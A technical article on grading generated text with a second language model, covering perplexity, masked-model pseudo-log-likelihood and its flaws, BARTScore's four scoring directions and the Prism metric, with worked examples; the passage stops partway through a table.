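# Scoring generated text with an external language model: BARTScore, masked-language-model pseudo-likelihood, fluency and faithfulness

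## Using a second language model to score text

A language model learns from large amounts of writing to predict missing or upcoming words. It can then assign a probability to any sentence, including one that another program wrote. Researchers who build systems for summarising, translating or conversing use these probabilities to grade the output, treating a high probability under a well-trained model as some evidence that the text is good. The model that supplies the probabilities, called the scorer, is separate from the system whose output it grades.

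Generated text is hard to grade because a summary or a translation has no single right answer. Two competent translators will translate the same sentence differently, so a program cannot mark translations against an answer key. Human judgment remains the standard, but it is expensive and does not scale, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*. Nearly all researchers therefore use automatic metrics. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95 per cent of them. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent over the same years.

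The source is the system's input, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. The candidate, which many papers call the "hypothesis", is the system's output. A reference is a version that a person wrote for the same source. Fluency concerns only the candidate's form, and *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) defines it as freedom from formatting problems, capitalisation errors and obviously ungrammatical sentences. Faithfulness, which papers also call factuality or factual consistency, means that the source supports every statement in the candidate.

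A summary can score high on fluency and low on faithfulness, or the reverse. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) includes machine summaries of a news story in which a Buckingham Palace guard slips on a manhole cover while a tourist films him. One summary reads smoothly, but a misplaced "he" implies that the tourist fell. Experts gave it 4.7 out of 5 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another gets the facts right but says the incident was "caught on camera camera camera", and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Crowd workers gave the same two summaries scores between 2.8 and 3.4 on both measures, so how well a metric agrees with human ratings can depend on who the raters are. Reference summaries can also score poorly, and the experts gave one about a footballer only 2.0 for consistency.

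### Probability, log-likelihood and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the beginning of a text, the commonest kind of model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for the whole text y, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T:

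p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁) × p(end | y₁ … y_T)

The bar means "given". The last factor is the probability that the text stops where it does. In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2024), Cotterell, Svete and colleagues note that many authors wrongly leave it out. Without that factor, a sentence cut off halfway would always be at least as probable as the complete one.

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then gives "cat" 0.1, "slept" 0.25 and the end-of-text token 0.8. The product is 0.01. Multiplying many probabilities can give a number too small for a computer to represent accurately, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The sum is called the log-likelihood, and here it is −0.69 − 2.30 − 1.39 − 0.22 ≈ −4.61. Dividing by the four tokens, dropping the minus sign and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, here about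 3.2. This is roughly the perplexity of a model choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Text that is more predictable to the model has a lower perplexity.

Replacing "cat" with "lynx", which has a probability of 0.001, and leaving everything else unchanged raises the perplexity from 3.2 to 10, although the sentence is just as grammatical and "lynx" is only rarer in print. Length also matters. A twenty-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −13.9, far below that of the cat sentence, but its perplexity of 2 is better. A metric that sums the log-probabilities and one that averages them can therefore rank the same two texts in opposite orders.

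### Three kinds of scorer

Scorers differ in what they have to go on when they predict a token. Take the word "slept" in "The cat slept soundly".

An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2, reads from left to right, so it predicts the word after "The cat" from those two words alone. Its predictions are exactly the factors that the chain rule multiplies to get the probability of the whole text.

A masked language model, such as BERT, uses the text on both sides of a gap. In "The cat ___ soundly", it uses both "The cat" and "soundly", which gives it more evidence about the missing word than "The cat" alone. But because each prediction also depends on later words, multiplying the predictions together doesn't give the probability of the sentence. Researchers can still hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities, and they call the total a pseudo-log-likelihood.

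In an encoder-decoder model such as BART, the encoder reads all of one text and the decoder predicts a second text from left to right. If the first text is an article about a cat and the second is a summary that begins "The cat slept", the model predicts "slept" from the entire article plus "The cat". These predictions give the probability of the second text given the first, called a conditional likelihood. BARTScore is a family of metrics built on this likelihood. An autoregressive model can also produce it if the user places the first text before the second and counts only the second text's tokens.

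### Other ways of grading text

The oldest metrics still in wide use count shared words. BLEU, the usual choice for translation, measures how many of the candidate's short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. ROUGE does a similar count for summaries. Both give good paraphrases low scores, but BLEU still appears in 81.5 per cent of the machine translation papers that Yang and colleagues collected.

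BERTScore compares tokens by similarity of meaning instead of requiring exact matches. It pairs each token in the candidate with the reference token whose contextual BERT vector is closest. These vectors handle synonyms well but negation badly, and Oliva and colleagues warn that two sentences with opposite meanings may appear similar.

COMET and BLEURT are pretrained models fine-tuned on human ratings to predict the rating a new candidate would get. This requires a collection of existing ratings, which is available for translation but not for many other tasks.

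The newest approach is to prompt a large language model to give a verdict in words. Yang and colleagues found this approach in fewer than 1 per cent of papers before 2023 and in 46 per cent in 2025. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, provide a current example from the yearly contest for translation metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They prompted GPT-5.4 to rate each translated segment, without requesting a list of errors or a justification for the score. Scoring the official test data took 68 million input tokens and nearly 11 million output tokens.

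Likelihood scoring uses the probability a model assigns to the candidate text as the score, so it needs neither human ratings nor a verdict from the model. Yuan and colleagues argued for it partly because a metric like BERTScore uses a model's internal vectors but wastes the output layer, which learned to predict words during pretraining. Surveys do not always separate likelihood scorers from judges, and Oliva and colleagues list BARTScore among the judges. The difference matters to users because they can tell a judge which quality to rate, but with a likelihood scorer they have to work out which quality the probability reflects.

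### Testing a metric against people

Researchers test a metric by running it on candidates that people have already rated and checking how far the two sets of scores agree. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it reflects the size of differences and can be distorted by a few outliers. Spearman correlation compares only the two rank orders. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of candidates. Four summaries form six pairs, and if the metric orders five of them as people do and one the other way round, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 0.83, and guessing gives about 0.5. All three correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

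A metric can rank single texts, or it can rank the systems that wrote them, usually by averaging its scores for each system. Doing well at one task is weak evidence of doing well at the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics on both. It evaluated system rankings with soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely the statistical confidence that one system beats another, calculated from a metric's scores, matches the confidence calculated from human ratings. On the language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 0.849 and shared first place. On the segment-level measure, the same judge scored 0.489, while chrF, which only counts shared character sequences, scored 0.554. Averaging probably explains part of the gap, since random errors on single texts cancel over a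 test set. But Lavie and colleagues call the strong results of the simple metrics surprising and say that they need more analysis.

UvA-MT, one entry in that contest, graded each translation by the average likelihood of its tokens under Gemma 3 12B, after a calibration step meant to align likelihood with estimated quality. It got 0.466 for ranking systems, below the 0.509 of a control metric that used only the source text. UvA-MT worked without references, which is a handicap, but GEMBA-v2, a judge that also had none, reached 0.811. A single entry cannot settle how useful likelihood is, but it shows that a recent and fairly large model does not guarantee a useful score.

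The newer judges also have weaknesses. Among papers that report how well a judge agrees with people, Yang and colleagues found moderately high correlations for overall quality, but medians near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge compared it with human ratings.

Correlations from different test sets are not comparable, because a test is easier when the systems in it differ widely in quality. Yuan and colleagues report that PRISM, an earlier likelihood metric based on a paraphrasing model, has a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with fluency ratings on the Newsroom test set and 0.25 on SummEval. They describe Newsroom as having only seven systems, whose quality is easy to distinguish.

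### The test sets

Papers in this area reuse the same few collections. Fabbri and colleagues built one of them, SummEval. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced another, QAGS, in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, where they found existing metrics largely insensitive to factual errors.

| Test set | Candidates | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail news articles by 16 models | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance |
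| Newsroom | Summaries of 60 articles by 7 methods | Coherence, fluency, informativeness, relevance |
| REALSumm | Summaries by 24 systems | How much of the reference's content the summary covers |
| QAGS | 235 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 239 from XSUM, another news collection | Whether each sentence is factually correct given the article |
| Rank19 | 373 source sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence | Which of the two is correct |
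| WMT19 | Machine translations into English from seven languages | Which of two translations is better |

In SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues tested some simple statistics alongside evaluation metrics. One statistic measures the length of the passages a summary copies from its article. When used to rank systems, it had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with expert consistency ratings, higher than that of nearly every metric they tried. Copied text is also easy to predict from the article, so a likelihood scorer could do well on this test by rewarding copying.

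*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each set isolating one point of English grammar, as in "The cats annoy Tim" against "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Length and word choice also affect a sentence's probability, as in the lynx example above, so the templates that generate the pairs keep the two sentences equally long and let them differ in at most one vocabulary item. GPT-2, the best of the four models in the original test, got 81.5 per cent of the pairs right, against 88.6 per cent for individual people. BLiMP contains no system output and no ratings to correlate with model scores, and real candidates are not matched for length and vocabulary as its pairs are.

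## Pseudo-likelihood: how a masked language model scores a sentence

The pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) is the usual way to score a whole sentence with a masked model such as BERT. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, set out the version that most later work follows. They mask each token in a separate copy of the sentence, run the model on every copy, and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to the original tokens at the masked positions.

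"The cat slept soundly" needs four copies. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Copy | Hidden token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ___ cat slept soundly | The | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| The ___ slept soundly | cat | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| The cat ___ soundly | slept | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| The cat slept ___ | soundly | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The PLL is the total of the last column, −6.44. For a sentence W with tokens w₁ to w_T, the formula is

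PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | W₋ₜ)

where W₋ₜ is the sentence with token t hidden. Pseudo-perplexity is the matching average over a collection of sentences containing N tokens in all:

PPPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ PLL(W))

For the cat sentence alone, the pseudo-perplexity is 5. Pseudo-perplexities are not directly comparable between models that split words into tokens differently. Salazar and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing by the number of words instead of the number of tokens.

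The method is slow because a 30-token sentence takes 30 runs of the model, where GPT-2 needs one, although the masked copies can run in parallel. To score a sentence in one run, Salazar and colleagues trained a copy of BERT to estimate the PLL directly. It takes the unmasked sentence and outputs one number, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the PLL computed the slow way.

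### From spatial statistics to BERT

The statistician Julian Besag introduced pseudo-likelihood in 1975 for problems unrelated to language. Suppose an ecologist records whether a plant grows in each square of a 10 by 10 grid and wants a model in which neighbouring squares affect each other. Computing the probability of one pattern requires a sum over all 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to add up one by one. But computing the probability of a single square given all the others requires a sum over only two cases, plant or no plant. Besag's method replaces the likelihood of the whole grid with the product of these single-square probabilities. *Calibration of conditional composite likelihood for Bayesian inference on Gibbs random fields* (2015) describes it as one of the earliest ways to avoid the full sum.

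Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, interpreted BERT's training as maximising PLL by sampling. Computing the full PLL of every training sentence would take too long, but a training program can hide one random token and use its log-probability to estimate the average over all positions. BERT's training only approximates this because it hides several tokens at once, which leaves less context for each prediction than the formula assumes. Wang and Cho also proposed ranking sentences of equal length by adding up the model's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. They did not test this ranking, but Salazar and colleagues did, using log-probabilities instead of raw scores.

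Besag's statistician starts with a model of the whole grid and derives the single-square probabilities from it. But BERT's training produces single-token probabilities directly, and nobody has written down a model of the whole sentence from which they follow.

### A language of three sentences

PLL resembles a log-likelihood but can rank sentences in the opposite order. In a language with only three sentences, "San Francisco" might have a probability of 0.1, and "the dog" and "the cat" 0.45 each.

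The chain rule gives "San Francisco" a log-likelihood of log 0.1 + log 1 = −2.30, because one sentence in ten begins with "San" and "Francisco" always follows. "The dog" gets log 0.9 + log 0.5 = −0.80, because the other nine begin with "the", which is followed equally often by "dog" and "cat". The PLL instead scores each word given the other. Both words of "San Francisco" are certain in this context, so its PLL is 0, the highest possible value. In "the dog", "the" is certain before "dog", but "dog" has probability 0.5 after "the", so the PLL is log 0.5 = −0.69.

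| Sentence | Probability | Log-likelihood | PLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 |
| the dog | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.69 |
| the cat | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.69 |

Converting the PLLs back from logarithms gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of the three sentences. Dividing each by 2 makes them add up to 1, but then "San Francisco" gets 0.5 when its real share is 0.1.

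A more sophisticated correction would not help here, because the gap predictions reflect only how well the words in a phrase predict each other, not how common the phrase is. If "San Francisco" made up 90 per cent of this language and the other two sentences 5 per cent each, every gap would still have the same possible answers with the same probabilities. Real languages are less extreme, because most words occur in many different sentences.

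The effect is still large in real models. Salazar and colleagues scored the same phrase with GPT-2 and with RoBERTa, a later model of the BERT type trained on more text. GPT-2 gave a log-likelihood of −8.693, the sum of −7.749 for "San" with nothing before it and −0.944 for "Francisco" after "San". RoBERTa gave a PLL of −1.006, the sum of −0.006 for "San" and −1.000 for "Francisco". The two models give "Francisco" similar probabilities, 0.39 and 0.37. Almost all of the difference comes from "San", which has a probability of about 0.0004 as an opening word under GPT-2 and 0.994 before "Francisco" under RoBERTa.

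For grading text this can be an advantage. A translation shouldn't score lower for mentioning San Francisco if the original does, and PLL removes much of the penalty for rare names. It also treats positions in a sentence more evenly. GPT-2 has little context at the start of a sentence, so it gives opening words lower probabilities than later ones. Salazar and colleagues averaged BERT's log-probabilities by position over a set of speech transcripts and found them roughly level, apart from a drop at the last word and, for models trained on text with capitals, another at a lower-case first word. PLL therefore grows roughly in proportion to length, so there is reason to divide it by the number of tokens when candidates differ in length.

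### Choosing between transcripts and translations

In their main experiments, Salazar and colleagues (2020) used PLL to choose among the outputs of another system. A speech recogniser produced 100 transcripts for each recording in LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and scored how well each transcript fitted the audio. They multiplied each transcript's PLL by a weight tuned on separate recordings, added the result to the recogniser's score, and picked the transcript with the highest total. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words of the correct transcript. LibriSpeech has two test sets, test-clean and the harder test-other.

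| Scorer added to the recogniser | test-clean | test-other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.26 | 20.37 |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | 5.30 | 17.26 |
| BERT-large | 5.25 | 16.97 |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.05 | 16.79 |
| BERT-base, trained only on LibriSpeech text | 4.79 | 16.50 |
| BERT-base, further trained on LibriSpeech text | 4.58 | 15.96 |
| Best possible choice from the 100 | 2.81 | 12.85 |

On test-clean, RoBERTa-large removed about half of the errors that a perfect choice would have removed. Its lead over GPT-2 is weak evidence for masked models, because it was trained on 160 gigabytes of text and GPT-2 on 40. BERT, trained on only 17, is a better comparison, and it beat GPT-2 by 0.05 points on test-clean and 0.29 on test-other. Salazar and colleagues also quote results from Shin, Lee and Jung, who tried mask-based scoring on speech in 2019 with shallow models trained from scratch. Their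 two-way model beat their left-to-right model by a clearer margin, scoring 5.65 on test-clean against 6.11.

The scorer's training text mattered at least as much. The small BERT trained only on LibriSpeech's text collection, about 4 gigabytes, beat RoBERTa-large. The recogniser's transcripts contain no capitals or punctuation, and switching from a cased BERT to an uncased one lowered the error rate from 5.41 to 5.14. Left-to-right scorers are also sensitive to their training text. When Wang and Cho scored text with a model trained on Wikipedia, it gave perplexities of 279 and 331 to random text generated by BERT and 314 to real sentences from published novels.

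Pseudo-perplexity can help a user avoid a poor scorer, because the user can measure it beforehand on good text of the kind to be scored. Salazar and colleagues compared seven masked models on LibriSpeech, and a model with lower pseudo-perplexity per word never had a higher error rate than one with higher pseudo-perplexity.

The single-run shortcut worked fairly well. On the easier set of development recordings, the further-trained BERT had an error rate of 4.37 with one run per token and 4.61 with one run per sentence. Giving BERT the unmasked sentence without training it to estimate PLL raised the rate to 5.79, still below the recogniser's own 7.17. Salazar and colleagues think BERT can score unmasked sentences at all because its original training sometimes left the token to be predicted unchanged, or replaced it with a random one, instead of masking it.

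The gains were smaller in translation, and it hardly mattered whether the model read in one direction or both. The largest gain was on Slovak talks translated into English, where RoBERTa-large raised the BLEU score from 29.20 to 30.87. GPT-2 reached 30.76 on the same talks, and it beat BERT-large on two of the three language pairs into English. A multilingual BERT covering about 100 languages gave no consistent improvement for translations into Vietnamese, German and Arabic.

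In all these experiments, the recogniser or translation system also scored how well each candidate matched its source. PLL doesn't use the source, so the results show only how useful it is as a measure of fluency when another score covers the content. In one recording of the words "clapping truth into", the recogniser's first choice was "clasping truth and". Adding GPT-2's score changed this to "class in truth and", which uses more common words but is further from the sound, while adding BERT's score gave "clasping truth in".

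In a second example from the same paper, a Galician sentence names the American Civil Liberties Union, and BERT's score promoted a translation containing the phrase "the Union by the Union of LiberCivities". Salazar and colleagues count this as an improvement because it restores a fragment of "Liberties" that the other candidates had dropped. But "LiberCivities" isn't a word, and a measure of fluency should penalize it.

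### Words that come in pieces

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found a reason why PLL can score unusual words too highly. A model's vocabulary has a fixed size, so its tokeniser splits many uncommon words into pieces. BERT's tokeniser splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. The standard procedure hides one piece at a time and leaves the other two visible, and very little besides "so" can come before "##uven ##ir". Each piece therefore gets a high probability even though "souvenir" may be quite unexpected in its sentence, which is the San Francisco effect within a single word.

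They measured the effect on 782 pairs of short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir", in which BERT's tokeniser splits about a fifth of the words. Sentences with more tokens scored higher on average, even though every extra token adds a negative number to the PLL and should lower the score. The sentences are all five to seven words long, so much of the variation in token count probably comes from split words, whose pieces lower the PLL very little. The PLLs were also too high for rare words and correlated only weakly with GPT-2's log-likelihoods for the same sentences.

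Their repair, called PLL-word-l2r (for "left to right"), hides the target piece together with all later pieces of the same word. The model predicts "so" with the whole of "souvenir" hidden, then "##uven" with "so" in place, then "##ir" with both earlier pieces in place. The rest of the sentence stays visible throughout. In symbols, with s_w,t for piece t of word w,

PLL-word-l2r(W) = Σ_w Σₜ log P(s_w,t | all other words, earlier pieces of w)

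Within the word, this is the ordinary chain rule, so the three numbers add up to a log-probability for "souvenir" in its context. The number of masks shows how many pieces the word has, so this is not quite the word's probability among all words.

Kauf and Ivanova also tried hiding the entire word for every piece. That overcorrects, because the model then has to predict "##ir" without knowing that "so ##uven" comes before it. The three versions gave these percentages of correct choices on BLiMP, the collection of matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

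| Model | Original PLL | PLL-word-l2r | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| BERT-large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |

The repaired score brings RoBERTa-large to within about a point of individual human accuracy on BLiMP, which is 88.6 per cent. RoBERTa gains more than BERT, probably because its tokeniser splits about a quarter of the words in ordinary English text, while BERT's splits only 8 per cent. The gains are modest, but BLiMP is a mild test for this flaw because the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words. Competing summaries or translations can differ in every word, and one may contain far more split words than the other.

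PLL-word-l2r corrects the score only within words. "San" and "Francisco" are separate words, so each is still visible when the model predicts the other. Synonyms also still affect the score. "Laptop" can lose probability merely because "computer" would fit the same gap. For this reason, Kauf and Ivanova expect the score to be most useful for closely matched sentences or multiple-choice questions. They tested it only on English, and it may behave differently in languages that build long words out of many parts.

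### Predictions that contradict each other

A more basic objection is that a masked model's predictions may not belong to any single probability distribution over sentences. *CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates this with two-word sentences made of "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in second place, and 0.9 in first place when the second word is "yes". Multiplying these gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.81. But if the model also gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 in first place, and 0.1 in second place when the first word is "yes", the same sentence gets a probability of 0.01.

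A left-to-right model's probabilities can't be inconsistent in this way. The yes-no language has four possible sentences, and their probabilities sum to one, so three numbers are enough to determine the distribution. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three: the probabilities of "yes" as the first word, "yes" after "yes", and "yes" after "no". A masked model supplies four, one for each position and possible neighbour, and four freely chosen numbers need not fit any single distribution.

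Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, generalise the count. For sentences of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V, a distribution has V^L − 1 free values, while the single-gap predictions have L × (V^L − V^(L−1)), or nearly L times as many. Perfectly learned predictions would still be consistent, because they would all describe the same language. But BERT's training estimates each prediction separately without enforcing consistency, so the predictions may violate Bayes' rule, as *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) points out.

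To measure how inconsistent real models are, Young and colleagues built 7,431 sets of four word pairs that fit the same context. In the sentence "Brown cats are the most common type of pets in America", for example, the first two words could also be "Brown dogs", "White cats" or "White dogs". Eight gap predictions connect the four pairs, and in any consistent distribution seven of them determine the eighth. Under RoBERTa-large, the value calculated from the other seven differed from the model's actual prediction by an average of 0.79 in log-probability, roughly a factor of 2.2. In one example the calculated value was greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. Young and colleagues acknowledge that their method of collecting the word pairs was somewhat unprincipled and that other choices might change the figures.

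One can compute a PLL and rank candidates by it even when the model's predictions are inconsistent, but the inconsistency weakens the most natural theoretical defence of the score. Wang and Cho had argued that BERT is a Markov random field, which defines a proper distribution over sentences of a given length and whose unnormalised log-probabilities are sums like the PLL. Cho later withdrew the claim in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, because he had overlooked that each token also serves as context for the predictions at all the other positions. Dividing the exponential of the PLL by a constant still gives a valid distribution, and the constant doesn't change the ranking of sentences of equal length. But the new distribution's predictions for masked tokens generally differ from BERT's.

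Whether the new distribution is at least a good one is a question that Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, could answer exactly for two hidden tokens at a time. They used sentences from XSUM and from SNLI, a dataset of short sentences for testing logical inference, and compared several ways of getting a joint probability for the pair. One hides both tokens and multiplies the two predictions as if they were independent. Another multiplies the two single-gap predictions and normalises the result, which is the PLL approach. A third searches for the consistent distribution whose gap predictions come closest to BERT's. For neighbouring tokens the perplexities per token, where lower is better, were:

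| Method | BERT-base, SNLI | BERT-base, XSUM | BERT-large, SNLI | BERT-large, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent predictions | 74.7 | 39.3 | 104.1 | 103.9 |
| Normalised product (PLL) | 126.1 | 47.6 | 93.3 | 36.7 |
| Closest consistent distribution | 21.6 | 8.4 | 15.6 | 6.6 |

With BERT-base, treating neighbouring words as independent worked better than the normalised product, even though neighbouring words clearly aren't independent. With BERT-large, the normalised product worked better. The closest consistent distribution was the best by a wide margin in every case, so BERT's predictions contain much more information about which words go together than multiplying them recovers. But calculating that distribution takes over 28,000 runs of the model for a single pair of tokens, and Torroba Hennigen and Kim can't extend the method to whole sentences.

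### A language with known probabilities

None of these comparisons can use the true probabilities of English, because nobody knows them. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They derived a grammar with 2.5 million weighted rules from 500,000 sentences of fiction, generated 7.5 million new sentences from it, and trained small models on those sentences. They could then use the grammar to calculate the true probability of every token, both from the words before it and from the words on both sides.

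The best possible pseudo-perplexity on this language is 63.9, and three masked models scored between 71.1 and 71.9, at least 11 per cent higher. The best possible ordinary perplexity is 183.1, and two left-to-right models scored 192.8 and 194.2, about 5 and 6 per cent higher. The left-to-right models' log-probabilities also followed the true ones more closely, accounting for about 97 per cent of the variation, compared with about 93 per cent for the masked models.

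These models have only 10 to 16 million parameters, and the left-to-right ones are slightly larger, so the ranking might not carry over to full-sized scorers. But the two optimum values come from the grammar and don't depend on any model. They show that a perfect masked model would have about a third of the perplexity of a perfect left-to-right model of the same language. So if BERT's pseudo-perplexity on a text is lower than GPT-2's perplexity, that doesn't show which model is better.

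### Nonsense that scores well

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) proposed another way to score sentences with a masked model in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, and compared it with PLL at predicting human judgments of sentences. Their method hides every word, then restores the words one at a time in random order. It records each word's log-probability just before restoring it and adds up the results. Any single order is a valid use of the chain rule, but different orders give different totals because a masked model's predictions are inconsistent, so they average over 100 orders.

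The totals are fairly close together. For natural sentences under RoBERTa, the standard deviation across orders was about 6 per cent of the average. The inconsistency can still matter, because for a sentence with a log-probability of −50 the standard deviation is about 3, easily enough to swap two candidates of similar quality.

On randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences, PLL was at least as good as the new score at predicting which sentence people considered more likely. Golan and colleagues then replaced words in natural sentences to create pairs that the two scores ranked in opposite order. They made 40 such pairs for each of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another two-way model, and showed all 120 to 30 people. On these pairs, PLL predicted people's judgments much less well than the new score did for all three models.

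In one of the worst cases, PLL under RoBERTa gave −21.86 to "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" and −71.13 to "In most other high priority packages were affected". All 30 people chose the second sentence, which is odd but recognisably English. The averaged score also ranked the second sentence higher, at −61.60 against −164.70. Several of the other strings that PLL wrongly preferred consist largely of long, uncommon words such as "disproportionately" and "methamphetamine". Tokenisers tend to split such words, so the flaw that Kauf and Ivanova described probably explains part of the failure.

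A translation system is unlikely to produce anything like the Stravinsky string, so PLL can still do well on ordinary test sets. The danger is greater if a developer trains a system to maximise PLL, because training would then search for high-scoring text, much like the search that produced these examples.

Such searches also find errors in left-to-right scoring. In the main experiment, with 100 participants and nine models, Golan and colleagues used their averaged score for the masked models and ordinary log-likelihood for GPT-2. GPT-2's scores matched people's judgments best overall, followed by RoBERTa's. But GPT-2 assigned a slightly higher probability to "We either wish for it or ourselves do" than to "I always cover for him and make excuses", and all ten people who saw that pair disagreed.

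## Conditional likelihood: how BARTScore works

A pseudo-log-likelihood depends only on the candidate. Checking a summary against its article, or a translation against a reference, requires a score that also depends on the second text. BARTScore computes such a score with BART, an encoder-decoder model that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2019. In BART's initial training, the encoder receives a damaged passage, such as one with stretches of words hidden, and the decoder is trained to predict the original passage one token at a time. Researchers can then train BART further on other pairs of texts, such as articles and their summaries.

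BARTScore uses BART to score existing text rather than generate new text. The encoder receives one text, such as the article, and the decoder receives the candidate's tokens. BART then computes the probability of each token given the article and the candidate's earlier tokens, even if it gave other words a higher probability at those earlier positions. Because the whole candidate is available in advance, one run of the model gives all the probabilities, while a PLL needs a run for every token.

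Yuan and colleagues combine them with this formula, where x is the text the encoder reads, y is the text being scored, and ωₜ is a weight for token t:

BARTScore = Σₜ ωₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The weights can make some tokens count more than others. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring common words such as "the", giving more weight to words that occur in few documents, and weighting each token by its prior probability. None of these did better than equal weights, so in practice BARTScore weights every token equally, and a wrong name lowers the score no more than an equally improbable preposition.

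### Four directions

The formula applies to any two texts in either order. Yuan and colleagues define four uses:

| Text the encoder reads → text scored | Their name | A high score suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Source → candidate | Faithfulness | the candidate is a likely output for this source |
| Reference → candidate | Precision | the candidate adds little that the reference lacks |
| Candidate → reference | Recall | the candidate covers what the reference contains |
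| Average of the last two | F score | candidate and reference have much the same content |

Suppose the source is "Engineers found cracks in the old bridge on Monday, and the council closed it for repairs." The reference is "The bridge is closed for repairs", and the candidate is "The bridge is closed". With invented probabilities, and leaving out punctuation and end markers, two of the directions work out like this:

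| Token | Source → candidate | Log | Candidate → reference | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| bridge | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| closed | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| for | | | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| repairs | | | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Sum | | −2.53 | | −4.33 |
| Average | | −0.63 | | −0.72 |

The source makes every word of the candidate fairly likely, so no word stands out in the source-to-candidate score. In the candidate-to-reference score, nearly all of the loss comes from "for repairs", which the candidate leaves out. If the candidate included those words, all six reference tokens might have a probability of 0.9, for an average log-probability of −0.11. If the candidate had instead added words such as "after protests", they would lower the reference-to-candidate score, but the candidate-to-reference score might hardly change.

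The −0.63 and the −0.72 are based on the probabilities of different texts, so they don't show that the candidate is more faithful than complete. Only scores in the same direction are worth comparing, preferably for the same source.

The name "faithfulness" for the first direction is misleading, because Yuan and colleagues also use that direction to measure fluency and coherence. A user who sees only the score can't tell what lowered it. In the example, changing "closed" to "open" makes the candidate false, and might lower that token's probability from 0.8 to 0.008. Changing "is" to "are" makes it ungrammatical, and might lower that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.005. If the other probabilities stay the same, each change divides the candidate's probability by 100 and lowers the average log-probability from −0.63 to −1.78. Even a harmless change of "closed" to "shut" lowers the score if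 BART assigns "closed" a higher probability.

### Prism, the forerunner

The idea of grading a text by its probability given another text is slightly older than BARTScore. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) introduced Prism, whose name comes from "probability is the metric". Prism treats evaluation as paraphrasing, so it scores a translation by how likely a paraphrasing model is to produce it from the reference.

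A translation identical to the reference should get the best score, but an ordinary paraphrasing model is trained to change the wording. Thompson and Post therefore used a translation model with about 745 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. They then used it to "translate" from a language into the same language, such as Czech into Czech, which it had never done in training. It gave a copy of the input almost as high a probability as its own output. A model trained on ParaBank 2, a collection of machine-made English paraphrases, gave a copy a lower probability than its own rewording.

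Thompson and Post print the model's log-probabilities for several candidates, given the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The token counts include the full stop and an end marker, and the sums follow from the printed values:

| Candidate | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason went to school at the University of Madrid. | 11 | −1.44 | −0.13 |
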